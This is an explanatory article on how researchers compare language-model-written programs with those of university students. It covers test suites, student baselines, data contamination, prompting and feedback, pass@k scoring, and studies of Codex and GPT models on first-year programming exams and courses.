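# Comparing code written by language models with code written by students

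## What these comparisons measure, and why students are the yardstick

Since 2022, teachers and researchers have been giving language models the same programming exercises and exams as university students and comparing the resulting programs. A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When people use one to turn a description in ordinary language into a program, they are using it as a code model. Much of this work focuses on first-year courses, where the tasks are short and the department already has marks for hundreds of students.

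The Rainfall problem, which teachers of programming have set since the early 1980s, is small enough to show whole. The program reads daily rainfall figures one at a time, ignores negative figures (which cannot be real), stops when it meets the marker 99999, and prints the average of the rest. Here is a typical novice attempt in Python, invented as an illustration:

```python
total = 0
count = 0
reading = int(input())
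while reading != 99999:
    if reading >= 0:
        total = total + reading
        count = count + 1
    reading = int(input())
print(total / count)
```

Given 2, 4 and 99999, the program correctly prints 3.0. If 99999 comes first, or only negative numbers come before it, the program tries to divide zero by zero and crashes. Soloway (1986), in *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, described how experts habitually check that the count is above zero before dividing. Beginners make more mistakes here than anywhere else in the problem. Seppälä, Ihantola and colleagues (2015), in *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is?*, examined 508 programs from first courses at three Finnish universities. The code for "no valid readings" was missing or wrong in 44%, 26% and 24% of the programs at the three universities. Only about 1% of the students got the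 running total wrong.

A current code model would more likely answer with something like this, also invented as an illustration:

```python
MARKER = 99999

def average_rainfall():
    """Return the mean of the valid readings, or None if there are none."""
    readings = []
    while (value := int(input())) != MARKER:
        if value >= 0:
            readings.append(value)
    if not readings:
        return None
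    return sum(readings) / len(readings)

average = average_rainfall()
print("No valid readings" if average is None else average)
```

Early models often missed the guard too. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of Codex, a code model that OpenAI released in 2021, on seven wordings of Rainfall, with fifty programs generated for each. The 350 programs averaged close to 50% on ten tests and did badly on input with no valid values. Students' programs also fail on such input, though not necessarily for the same reason.

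### From a program to a mark

A test suite is a set of inputs, each paired with the output that a correct program should give. An autograder is software that runs a test suite on every program a student hands in and works out a mark. Four tests are enough to separate the two programs above:

| Input | Expected output | Novice program | Model program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 99999 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
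| 2, −1, 4, 99999 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 99999 | No valid readings | crash | No valid readings |
| −1, 99999 | No valid readings | crash | No valid readings |

If the autograder gives a quarter of the marks for each test, the novice gets 50%. If it gives marks only to programs that pass every test, the novice gets nothing. If the teacher wrote only the top two tests, the novice gets full marks and ties with the model.

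Gaps like that occur in real courses. At Tampere University of Technology, one of the three universities that Seppälä and colleagues studied, students could submit their Rainfall program to an autograder as often as they liked. The autograder's tests did not cover every corner case, and nobody told the students. The researchers read the final submissions by hand and found that 24% still mishandled the case of no valid readings. A comparison that relied on those tests alone would probably have counted some faulty programs as correct, whether students or a model wrote them.

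### Where a model's program comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Its developers train it on a large amount of text. For Codex, according to Denny and colleagues, that included code from over 50 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in that text.

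To write a program, the model starts with the wording of the exercise and computes a score for every token it could add. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the program is complete. The program is not run during this process, but a coding agent also runs what it has written, reads the errors and revises.

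One prompt can lead to many programs because the model draws each token at random. A token with score *z* has a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often lower-scoring tokens are drawn. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the odds favor the higher-scoring one by about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 7.4 to 1 at 0.5. As the temperature nears 0, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. An early draw can change the rest of the program, since a program that opens with `def` will become a function and one that opens with `total = 0` probably will not.

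ChatGPT's programs for the same problem can differ in whether they work, not just in how they are written. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times. On about 40% of the problems from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python tasks, one of the five programs passed every test while another passed none.

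Researchers used to set the temperature to 0 to get the same answer every time, but that isn't enough. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical report from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He describes asking one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed the physicist Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because servers process many users' requests together. The number of requests in a group affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the tiny rounding differences that result sometimes change which token ranks highest. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, don't let users choose a temperature at all, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test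 Cases* (2025).

Run-to-run variation matters less for a large average than for a single program. *Validating Formal Specifications* ran GPT-5 three times on 43 items. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, although the number of valid answers changed from run to run on ten of the items. One run per task can therefore be enough for a comparison over hundreds of tasks, but a comparison over one exam with a dozen questions may come out differently if the model is run again.

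### Working, well built, well written

Even a reliable test score shows only whether a program works. Soloway pointed out that a program has two audiences, the computer that runs it and the person who reads it. Published comparisons therefore cover correctness (whether the program gives the right output), quality (whether it is built so that someone can understand it, change it and rely on it) and style (how the writer named, laid out and commented it, and which of several equivalent constructions they chose). People often conflate the three when they call code "better".

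The two Rainfall programs differ in correctness, quality and style. The model's program does better on correctness. On quality, each program has an advantage. The model's code is in a function that another program could reuse, but it stores every reading when a total and a count would do, so the novice's version needs less memory. In style, the model's program names the value that marks the end of the input, includes an explanatory comment and uses `:=`, a compact Python operator that many first-year students have never met. A grader might call that elegant, or take it as a sign that the student did not write the program.

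The line between style and the rest of quality is partly a convention. *CodeStylist* (2026), which presents a feedback tool for early programming courses, treats style as the most visible part of quality, covering naming, formatting, comments, organisation and readability. The tool does not address correctness, efficiency or deeper design. The distinction is still useful because someone can tidy every name and indent in a program without changing a bad design.

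Correctness is not a reliable guide to quality either. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) measured the quality of 65,663 Python programs from 73 models, using tools that inspect code without running it. Models that solved a similar share of the tasks still differed in quality, most clearly in the maintainability and structure of their programs.

What a researcher counts as a bug can change the success rate. Several early studies of Rainfall counted unnecessary code as a bug and reported that between 5% and 20% of first-course students solved the problem. Seppälä and colleagues treated it as a style flaw and found that 45%, 53% and 72% of programs at three universities were fully correct. The studies also differed in the wording of the task and the help available, among other things, so the rule on unnecessary code explains only part of the gap.

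Programming teachers have mostly focused on correctness. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (2023), a systematic review, lists more than eighty publications on tools that check correctness by running the program, 13 on maintainability and one on documentation. In *Programming Is Hard*, Becker, Denny and colleagues (2022) made the same observation about marking in introductory courses, and they then knew of no study on the style of AI-written code. Researchers studied correctness first largely because the tests already existed.

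### What students can and cannot stand for

Most of the students in these studies are taking CS1, the first university programming course. It covers variables, conditions, loops and functions, and then simple collections of data. Denny and colleagues describe one CS1 exam question that asks for the sum of a series of simulated dice rolls, and a harder one that asks for a sorted list of the entries that share the highest value in a table. CS2, which usually follows, teaches data structures (ways of organising data, such as trees) and the algorithms that work on them.

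A model's mark means little by itself, because 15 out of 16 could reflect a strong program or an easy test. Student marks help because the students did the same task under the same marking scheme, and there are enough of them to show the spread of scores. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) marked five AI systems by the scheme used for their first-year students at the University of Tartu. On one version of the first test, ChatGPT scored 15.75 out of 16, the same as the median student. The students' average was only 13.76 because some very low marks pulled it down, and the scheme gave zero to any program that did not compile. A reader who saw only ChatGPT's score and the student average would conclude that ChatGPT beat the typical student. Lepp and Kaimre present the student marks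 as a point of reference rather than as something for the AI systems to beat.

Student performance also varies from one course to the next. In the Rainfall studies that Seppälä and colleagues surveyed, none of 149 students solved the problem in an exam that left them about twenty minutes for it. At Tampere, where students had no time limit and an autograder to help, 72% did. A model that solved Rainfall half the time would do better than the first class but worse than the second.

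First-year students also can't stand in for professional developers, since some of them have been programming for only a few weeks. Researchers who want a stronger human baseline often use programming contests. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared C++ programs from three freely downloadable models with contest entries for the same 851 tasks. When they ran the programs, 9.3% of the models' programs triggered a memory or arithmetic violation, against 2.6% of the human ones. But the contest had accepted all the human programs, while the models' programs were first attempts. After the researchers controlled for length and for the share of tests passed, the odds of a violation were still about twice as high for the models. Contest programmers also work differently from a team maintaining a product. For example, 84% of their programs used a one-line shortcut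 that loads the whole C++ standard library.

It is harder to judge from a program what a student has learned. A working program is evidence of understanding only if the student wrote it and needed that understanding to do so. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026) stresses that students can now get code on demand without grasping its logic, and cites a course in which 40.5% of software engineering teams reported using a model in their semester project. A working program is also weak evidence of understanding when a model writes it. The systems that Lepp and Kaimre tested generally did better at writing whole programs than at answering short questions about the concepts behind them, such as what an interface (a list of operations that a piece of code promises to provide) may contain. A full mark for a program therefore did not show that a system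 had mastered the concepts the course meant to check.

Teachers run many of these studies because they want to know whether their assessments still work. Becker and colleagues asked in 2022 what an introductory course should look like once students can paste a task into a tool and get a solution. The first study in this line, from the same year, tested Codex on two CS1 exams. Software engineering researchers more often want to know what models can do and where they fail. Mahmud and colleagues, for instance, wanted human solutions in order to learn which faults are more common in generated code, so that checking could concentrate on those. Teachers also have to repeat these comparisons every year. When Lepp and Kaimre reused the questions from their 2025 round, ChatGPT's average on the final exam rose from 23.8 to 31.0 out of 33, moving from the bottom quarter of the students' range to the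 top quarter.

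## Setting up a fair comparison: students, tasks and prompts

Before comparing a model with students, a researcher has to choose a student baseline (the student programs or marks to compare the model's results with), the tasks, what information to give the model, and how many attempts to allow it. Any of these choices can change whether the model outperforms the students.

### Which students, and which of their programs

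An invigilated exam, which students sit with staff watching, gives the cleanest baseline because the teacher knows who wrote each program and every student had the same time and materials. But exam programs are short and rushed. If a model beats students in a twenty-minute Rainfall exam, the time limit may be most of the reason. Homework programs are longer and closer to ordinary programming, but the teacher can't tell whether a student had help from another person or a language model.

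Recent grades suggest that students now get considerable help from AI. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and coding. According to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades*, a press report on the study, the rise was 16 points larger where homework counted for more than the median share of the grade, but small and statistically insignificant elsewhere. If students had become better at the work, grades should have risen in the exam-heavy courses too.

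*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) compares homework with exams for the same students in a C programming course at Purdue University, which had 13 assignments and three invigilated written exams. The software, also called Argus, gives each student a suspicion score based on signs such as language features the course has not taught, or 30 or more new lines arriving at a rate of at least 15 a minute. In spring 2026, staff reviewed the students with the highest scores by hand and flagged 267 of the 584 students in the course (45.7%). Flagged students averaged 61.9% on the exams, against 73.5% for the others. A flag does not prove that a student used a model, and weaker students may be more tempted to use one, so the gap does not show that AI use lowered anyone's marks. It does show that homework is a poor guide to what nearly half of this class could do alone.

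Exams can also skew the comparison. If some students now practise less because models do their homework, their marks will drop and models will look better.

If students can submit more than once, the researcher also has to choose which submission to count. In an invented example, 200 students attempt a task, 80 pass on their first submission, and 150 have passed by their last. The students' success rate is 40% on first submissions, 75% on last submissions, and 100% if the researcher keeps only programs that passed. A model with a 60% success rate would do better than the students on first submissions and worse on last submissions, and no model could do better than the students if only passing programs are kept.

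First submissions are the natural match for a model's first answer, although students who know they can resubmit may hand in a rough draft to see what the autograder reports. Last submissions show what students can do with feedback, so the model should get feedback too. Keeping only passing programs makes sense for questions about quality or style, provided the researcher also drops the model's failed programs. If failing programs stay in, the researcher has to adjust for the share of tests passed, as Mahmud and colleagues did with their contest programs.

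Some students submit no program for a given task. In the Carnegie Mellon course discussed below, 936 students enrolled over ten semesters but only 721 attempted the assignment, because the course counted each student's best five projects out of six. If the students who skip a task are mostly those who would have struggled with it, the remaining students are too strong a baseline for a model, which usually has to attempt every task.

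Finally, mean scores alone give an incomplete comparison. Lepp and Kaimre found that all five AI systems beat the average student on the final exam, but none reached the top tenth of the class. Their first programming test also had a ceiling effect, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between the people taking it. The median student scored 15.7 out of 16 and two of the AI systems scored 16, so the test can't show how much better those two were than the median student.

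### How student code changed after 2022

Researchers often divide students into a pre-AI cohort, who did a task before code models were widely available, and a post-AI cohort, who did it afterwards. The release of ChatGPT is the usual dividing line.

The most direct evidence that the division matters comes from a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon, which kept one assignment essentially unchanged for five years. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* covers 2,066 submissions to that assignment, from five semesters before ChatGPT's release and five after. Nearly all the students were graduate students. They had to find the most influential users in a Twitter network with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks each member by the number and importance of the others who link to them. Everyone started from the same 60 lines of code and could finish by adding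 as few as 40. Students could submit as often as they liked, and an autograder ran the same tests each time. The course prohibited AI-assisted coding.

For each submission, the researchers counted the lines that had changed since the previous one, or since the starter code if it was the first. They call this count the edit distance. Between fall 2022 and spring 2025, the average edit distance per submission almost tripled, and the average total over all of a student's submissions grew almost tenfold. Elsewhere in the paper, they report increases in the medians of 300% and 500%. Final programs that earned full marks also became longer, and the median number of submissions rose from two to three.

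Scores moved the other way or did not change. From spring 2024, the average gain from one submission to the next fell steadily, and fewer submissions improved on the one before. Part of that may be arithmetic, since a student who needs more submissions to reach full marks gains less with each. Nearly everyone reached full marks in every semester except fall 2022. Comparing a model with these students on correctness alone would give about the same result for any cohort, but the results for length or style could differ considerably between cohorts.

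The researchers suspect that students were pasting in code from models, which tend to rewrite lines they weren't asked to change, but they could not observe this directly. They also note that students may have obtained solutions from earlier years, since the assignment never changed.

Projects at the University of Auckland changed later and differently. Shakil, Brabrand and Denny (2026) examined 260 team projects from a final-year course in *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era*. The median project had 2,300 lines of code in 2021, 3,700 in 2022 and 3,400 in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT. It then rose to 7,700 in 2024 and 11,000 in 2025. Average cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one, rose from 1.7 to 2.5. The share of comment lines hardly changed. Teams saved their work far more often than before, but the typical saved change was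 no larger, unlike the edits at Carnegie Mellon.

At Purdue the change came even later. The average suspicion score was 1.1 in spring 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, then about 2 in 2023 and 2024, 4.2 in 2025 and 11.9 in 2026. The label "post-AI" can therefore cover both a class whose code had barely changed and one in which staff flagged nearly half the students, so studies that use the label should also give the year.

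None of these three studies recorded which lines came from a model. Rahe and Maalej (2025) did monitor chatbot use in a small study, *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* They gave 37 students at the University of Hamburg an exercise and a chatbot, which 23 of them used. In 62% of the cases where the chatbot wrote code between two of a student's submissions, the second submission was closer to the chatbot's code than to the student's previous submission.

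A rule against AI does not guarantee that students wrote their code without it. Delphino (2025), in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, surveyed a class of about 120 in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Of the 49 valid respondents, 28% admitted using AI to generate code for an assignment when it was not allowed. The sample is small, and people tend to understate this kind of behaviour. Surveys of UK undergraduates found much higher rates, but they counted any use of AI in assessed work, allowed or not. Shakil and colleagues note rates of 53% in late 2023 and 88% a year later, and *Explain Your Code* (2026) cites a 2026 survey that found 94%.

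A pre-AI cohort avoids most of this, but has problems of its own:

- The line is blurry. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as the programmer types, became free for verified students in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release.
- Courses change for other reasons. The 2021 cohort at Auckland, and part of the 2022 cohort, worked partly from home during the pandemic, and 2021 contributed only 19 of the 260 projects.
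- Students copied before 2022 too. Delphino cites a 2003 study in which almost 80% of around 500 computing undergraduates admitted to cheating. And about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code, according to research from 2021 that *Explain Your Code* cites.
- Old tasks have had more time to end up in a model's training data.

A recent invigilated exam is probably good enough for measuring correctness, but a pre-AI cohort is much safer for quality or style. Mixing pre-AI and recent cohorts pulls the student average toward the model, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. One comparison of Java projects instead sets the 2021 cohort beside the 2024 cohort, which shows how student code changed between them.

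### Choosing the tasks

A model may have seen a task and its solution during training, a problem researchers call data contamination, so a correct answer may come partly from memory. Programming exercises are especially prone to this because teachers reuse them and students post solutions online. *Code Roulette* (2025) reports that most modern models score close to 100% on the best-known problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The study therefore used its own tasks, with details that set them apart from common online exercises, and checked the publication dates against the models' training cut-offs.

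Comparing a model's results on older and newer problems gives a rough measure of the effect. According to *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026), current models solve over 90% of HumanEval and of MBPP, a similar set, but do substantially worse on problems published after their training ended. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compared tasks from before and after the training cut-off of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In Java, the model's success rate dropped from 52.0% on the older tasks to 32.8% on the newer ones, and in Scala it dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, the rate was low on both older and newer tasks and did not drop.

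Newer problems could be harder, which would produce the same pattern. The flat results in OCaml and Haskell count somewhat against that explanation, though the model's scores in those languages were already low and could not have dropped much.

*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) altered known contest problems until the original solution no longer worked. For example, one problem asks for sums over parts of a fixed list, which a program can answer quickly by storing running totals. If the numbers may change between questions, those totals go out of date and the program needs a more elaborate data structure. Five older models solved 85.1% of the original problems on average but only 53.6% of the altered ones. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, still dropped by 33.3%. The altered problems often require a harder algorithm, so the drop reflects added difficulty as well as reliance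 on memory. But wrong answers often reused the old algorithm, which suggests that the models recognised the problem and overlooked the change.

Using an unpublished task removes most of the doubt about whether the students or the model have seen it before. However, other researchers can't repeat the study until someone publishes the task, and then it is no longer private. With a published task, a researcher can at least change the numbers and the story and check whether the model's score drops.

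Tasks with images test a model's ability to interpret pictures as well as its programming. Lepp and Kaimre's exam included questions about graphics programs, which they gave to the chatbots as screenshots. These were the only questions on which any chatbot scored zero. The chatbots often described correctly what a piece of code would draw but then failed to pick the matching picture. One mixed up the positions of a black square and a red circle. Leaving such questions out favours the model, so it is better to report their results separately.

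Task size also affects the comparison. Short functions are easy to test automatically, and a researcher can set hundreds of them, but both students and models reach top scores on them. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave six coding agents 20 whole projects from a website that marks undergraduate programming work. The human reference solutions average about ten files. On projects that came with some code already written, the best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5 in its coding agent Codex (which shares a name with the 2021 model), scored 79.2 out of 100 on the tests. On projects that started from nothing, it scored 69.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same agent scored 66.1 and 31.9. The two groups contained different projects, so the missing starting code does not explain the whole difference. Newer models have since replaced both of these, but the choice between short functions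 and whole projects can still change how competitors rank.

Whole projects are harder to compare because students often build them in teams and make different things. Lepp and Kaimre left their course's group projects out of the comparison because the creative freedom made the marking less consistent.

### What the model gets to see and do

The simplest method is to give the model the task exactly as students received it. Lepp and Kaimre did this in Estonian, with no added instructions, and marked the first answer. Anyone can repeat this, and it is roughly what a student in a hurry would do.

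Students know things that the task sheet leaves out. At Hamburg, Rahe and Maalej wrote a separate prompt for each assignment. They grouped related subtasks and, where an exercise built on an existing project, added the project's code, which was needed to solve it. They then judged the answers by the tutors' criteria, which included coding conventions that the course teaches but does not repeat in each exercise. If a model loses marks for breaking conventions it never saw, the comparison partly measures who attended the course. Researchers who tested models on a physics department's coding course also prepared their prompts. Any preparation risks doing some of the model's work, for example by breaking a hard problem into steps. A careful study publishes its prompts so that readers can judge how much help they contain.

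Feedback makes a larger difference. In *ChatGPT in the classroom*, Popovici (2024) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT all 72 lab exercises from a Bucharest university's second-year course on functional programming, a style that builds programs mostly by combining functions. Popovici ran the course's tests on each answer and, if a program failed, told ChatGPT only that there was an issue. If the next program also failed, Popovici sent a second message that pointed toward the cause, and then stopped.

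ChatGPT solved about 49 of the 72 exercises (68%) on the first try and about 62 (86%) after the follow-ups. The follow-ups helped most on long exercises, raising the success rate from 52% to 78% when the statement ran to several paragraphs, compared with 75% to 89% when it was a single sentence. The success rate on hard exercises was lower, at 57% on the first try and 71% after the follow-ups.

A student who pasted in each exercise and handed in the first reply would get 68%. To reach 86%, someone has to know that the first answer is wrong, and sometimes why. The students were not given tests for these exercises, and ChatGPT could not reliably write them, since only 70% of its tests were correct. A student working alone would therefore have ended up closer to 68%. But Popovici's students usually did these exercises in class with a teaching assistant at hand, so 86% may be the fairer figure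 to compare with their results.

The model should also have the same tools as the students. On their first programming test, Lepp and Kaimre gave Microsoft's M365 Copilot an average of 10.67 out of 16, compared with the students' 14.61. Two of its three programs earned full marks. The third had one misplaced set of quotation marks, so it did not compile (the computer could not translate it into a form it can run) and scored zero under the same rule that applied to students. Without that error, it would have earned 15 and raised Copilot's average to 15.67, above the students'. On the second test, Claude lost a full 16 points in the same way because of one missing line.

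The same rule applied to everyone, but students could run their programs during the test and would have seen the error message at once, while the chatbots had to get everything right without running their code. A coding agent would have been a fairer comparison for this test. On the final exam, students could not compile or run anything, so a chatbot was the right comparison and an agent would have had an unfair advantage.

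Running a model as an agent can raise its score a lot. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models a standardised exam in office software, which they took by writing code. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% as a coding agent, 32.6 points more than with a single answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%, a gain of 16.4 points. The two models were less than half a point apart with single answers but nearly 16 points apart as agents. The agents had error messages, time to make repairs and more software to work with, so the study can't separate the effects of these. The exam was not part of a programming course, but a description of a comparison with students is also incomplete if it names only the model and not how it was run.

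### How many attempts: pass@k

Since a model can write a different program each time, researchers often generate many and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* programs sampled from the model passes all the tests. The measure comes from the paper that introduced the original Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them are correct, then

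pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance that at least one is right.

If a model writes 50 programs for a task and 10 are correct, pass@1 is 1 − C(40, 1)/C(50, 1) = 1 − 40/50 = 0.20. For ten picks, C(40, 10) is about 848 million and C(50, 10) is about 10.27 billion, a ratio of 0.083, so pass@10 is about 0.92. The same model can therefore look weak or strong on the same task, depending on the number of picks.

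The Codex researchers showed that calculating the chance of at least one success in ten attempts directly from the 20% success rate, as 1 − 0.8¹⁰ or about 0.89, gives a result that is too low on average. The 20% is an estimate from 50 programs, and an unlucky batch raises the calculated chance of ten failures by more than a lucky batch lowers it.

Each of the *n* programs has to be a separate attempt at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the mistake of using the number of test cases as *n*. A single program that passes 10 of 50 tests is wrong, but the formula would then give it a pass@10 of 0.92.

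Studies normally calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@10 scores. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its pass@10 is about 0.9. If another model always solves one task in five and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 0.20, because more attempts don't help on tasks it can't do.

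For an exam with one submission, pass@1 is the figure to compare with students. The comparison is harder when students can resubmit. Pass@10 would be far too generous to the model for the Carnegie Mellon assignment, where the median student submitted two or three times. In the example above, pass@2 is 0.36 and pass@3 is 0.50. Even with the right *k*, the comparison is imperfect because students use the autograder's messages to repair their first program, while the model writes each program from scratch. Pass@k also counts a success if any of the *k* programs is correct, so a person or a test suite still has to pick out the correct one.

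The closest match lets the model resubmit under the students' own rules, with the same autograder messages and the same limit on attempts. Lu and colleagues did something similar, allowing between 2 and 18 submissions depending on the project. The first study of Codex on CS1 exams also limited the model's attempts and applied the students' penalties for wrong ones. When researchers can't do this, they can report pass@1 with the students' success rate on first submissions and leave later attempts out of the comparison.

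### Checking a published comparison

These questions catch most of the problems, and the methods section should answer them:

1. In what year did the students do the task, and was anyone watching? Homework from 2023 or later may contain a model's code.
2. Which submissions count? If every student program is correct, the researchers have left out the failures, and should have done the same for the model.
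3. Is there a median or a chart of the marks as well as a mean? If the typical student is close to full marks, the test can't rank anyone above them.
4. When did the task or its solutions first appear online, and when did the model's training end?
5. Did the model have what the students had, including the course's coding rules, any starter code and a way to run programs?
6. How many answers did the model give for each task, and who decided which one counted? A total from one run over a few tasks can hinge on one missing line.
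7. Which version of the model did the researchers test, when, and as a chatbot or as an agent?

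## Scoring correctness with the students' own tests and marks

Researchers can mark a model's program as if a student had submitted it. They run the course's test suite on it, apply the course's marking scheme and see where the total falls among the students' totals. The scheme determines how resubmissions, small mistakes and programs that do not run are marked, and one that is fair between students can still be very lenient or very harsh when applied to a model.

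### Codex sits two first-year exams

In September 2021, a few weeks after OpenAI opened Codex to outside developers, James Finnie-Ansley, Paul Denny and three colleagues gave it all 23 questions from two Python tests that a CS1 class had taken under supervision in 2020. Their paper came out in January 2022, and Denny and colleagues describe it as the first in a computing education venue to assess how well language models write code.

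The researchers pasted each question into Codex word for word and ran the resulting program on the test cases used to mark the students. If the output was wrong only by a missing comma or full stop, they corrected it, reasoning that a student using Codex would do the same. Codex's mark therefore includes the benefit of these small human corrections.

Students could resubmit after a wrong answer, losing 5% of the question's marks each time. Codex was scored the same way, with up to 10 attempts per question. If it solved a 2-mark question on the third attempt, it earned 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8 marks. A solution on the tenth attempt earned 1.1 marks.

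With a penalty that small, extra attempts can raise a model's average mark. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 40% chance of solving a question on each attempt, regardless of earlier failures. With one attempt, it would average 40% of the marks. With ten attempts and a 5% penalty for each failed one, it would average about 92%, because it would fail all ten only 0.6% of the time and lose about 7% of the marks to penalties.

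Codex solved 10 of the 23 questions on the first attempt. After retries and penalties it scored 15.7 out of 20 on one test and 19.5 out of 25 on the other, about 78% on each, so the questions it eventually solved must have carried more than 78% of the marks. The gain was smaller than in the invented case because Codex's failures clustered on certain kinds of question. It did badly on questions that banned a language feature, such as Python's `split()` command for cutting up text, and often used the feature anyway. It also did badly on questions that asked for shapes made of printed characters, especially where the student had to work out the rule from examples.

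The researchers averaged Codex's percentages on the two tests and compared the result with the averages of the 71 students who had taken both. Codex ranked 17th, just inside the top quarter. The comparison is fair in that the students' marks also reflected retries and penalties, although students have usually tried to fix a program before resubmitting it.

The same paper contains the Rainfall experiment from section 1, in which Codex's 350 programs averaged about 50% on ten tests. That average could come from 175 perfect programs and 175 that fail every test, or from 350 programs that each fail five tests. A teacher who gives marks only for complete solutions would give marks to half of the first batch and none of the second. The researchers also counted lines and sorted the programs by their general approach. Codex wrote quite varied programs from the same wording, though it mostly used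 the method a teacher would expect, such as a `for` loop when the rainfall figures came as a list and a `while` loop when the user typed them in.

*The Robots are Here* (Prather, Becker and colleagues, 2023) is the report of a working group that repeated the study in July 2023 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. According to Denny and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 99.5% and 94.4% under the same conditions, and only three of the 71 students did better. It also solved every Rainfall variant, apart from an occasional formatting error. The students' marks were from 2020, so the rise from 17th place to fourth came entirely from the change of model. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity, since Rainfall has decades of published solutions.

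Results on the CS2 exams were similar. Finnie-Ansley and a slightly different group tested Codex on data structures questions in a 2023 paper. Becker and Mac Namee (2024) report in *Generative AI in Computing Education* that Codex did almost as well there as on the CS1 tests, and that by the summer of 2023 GPT-4 scored 100% on every question except one, where it scored 90%. Codex's results were more uneven on the CS2 material, which an average over the whole exam hides. The exams still showed a difference between Codex and a strong student, but GPT-4 lost almost no marks.

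### Whole courses, with a pass mark instead of a class

Two papers from Carnegie Mellon University tested OpenAI's models on nearly all the work required in three Python courses. The 599 exercises comprised 530 multiple-choice questions and 69 coding tasks from eight projects. The researchers checked whether each model would have passed, without using students' marks.

Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?*, found that a version of GPT-3.5 failed all three programming courses it was tested on. Two of them, an introductory course and its sequel, each consist of five multiple-choice tests and require 70% on every test. The model passed one test in the introductory course and three in the sequel. The third course gives about 80% of its marks for projects and requires 70% in each of eight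 units and 75% overall. The model passed four units and finished with 67.3%. It did no worse on the intermediate material than on the introductory material.

*Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, which came out a few months later, passed all ten of the multiple-choice tests, averaging 85% in the introductory course and about 90% in the follow-on course. Across all the multiple-choice questions, the original GPT-3 got 37.5% right, GPT-3.5 about 64% and GPT-4 about 84%.

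For the projects, the researchers submitted each program to the course's autograder. If it lost marks, they gave the autograder's message to the model and submitted the revised program. They repeated this until the program earned full marks or the model returned the same program again.

| | First submission (of 760 points) | After feedback | Resubmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 407 (53.6%) | 505 (66.4%) | 59 |
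| GPT-4 | 545 (71.7%) | 634 (83.4%) | 56 |

In one example of these repairs, a program that loaded a table of books stored the number of pages as text, and the autograder returned a message that it should be a whole number. The revised program corrected that field and a similar one that the message had not mentioned, but it still stored the average rating as text. The next revision, after a second message, corrected that too.

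GPT-4 did worst on a project covering debugging, testing and packaging, finishing with 42 of 95 points after 34 resubmissions. Two of the project's tasks, worth 24 points, involved moving files or running commands, which the model could not do, so the researchers left them out and it scored nothing on them. On the testing task, the model saw only the percentage of code the tests had exercised, while students could also open a report listing the untested lines. In another project, the data file was too long to fit into the prompt, and GPT-4 failed until the researchers gave it a few sample records. Much of what it lost on these tasks reflects missing tools rather than weak programming. Other losses came from the model's own limitations, such as its failure to shorten an 81-character line to meet a style checker's 79-character limit.

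The paper's claim that GPT-4 passed "with no human involvement" is a little generous, because the researchers divided the projects into 32 tasks, divided some of those further, and cut instructions that would not fit. A student copying the work into a chatbot would have had to do the same.

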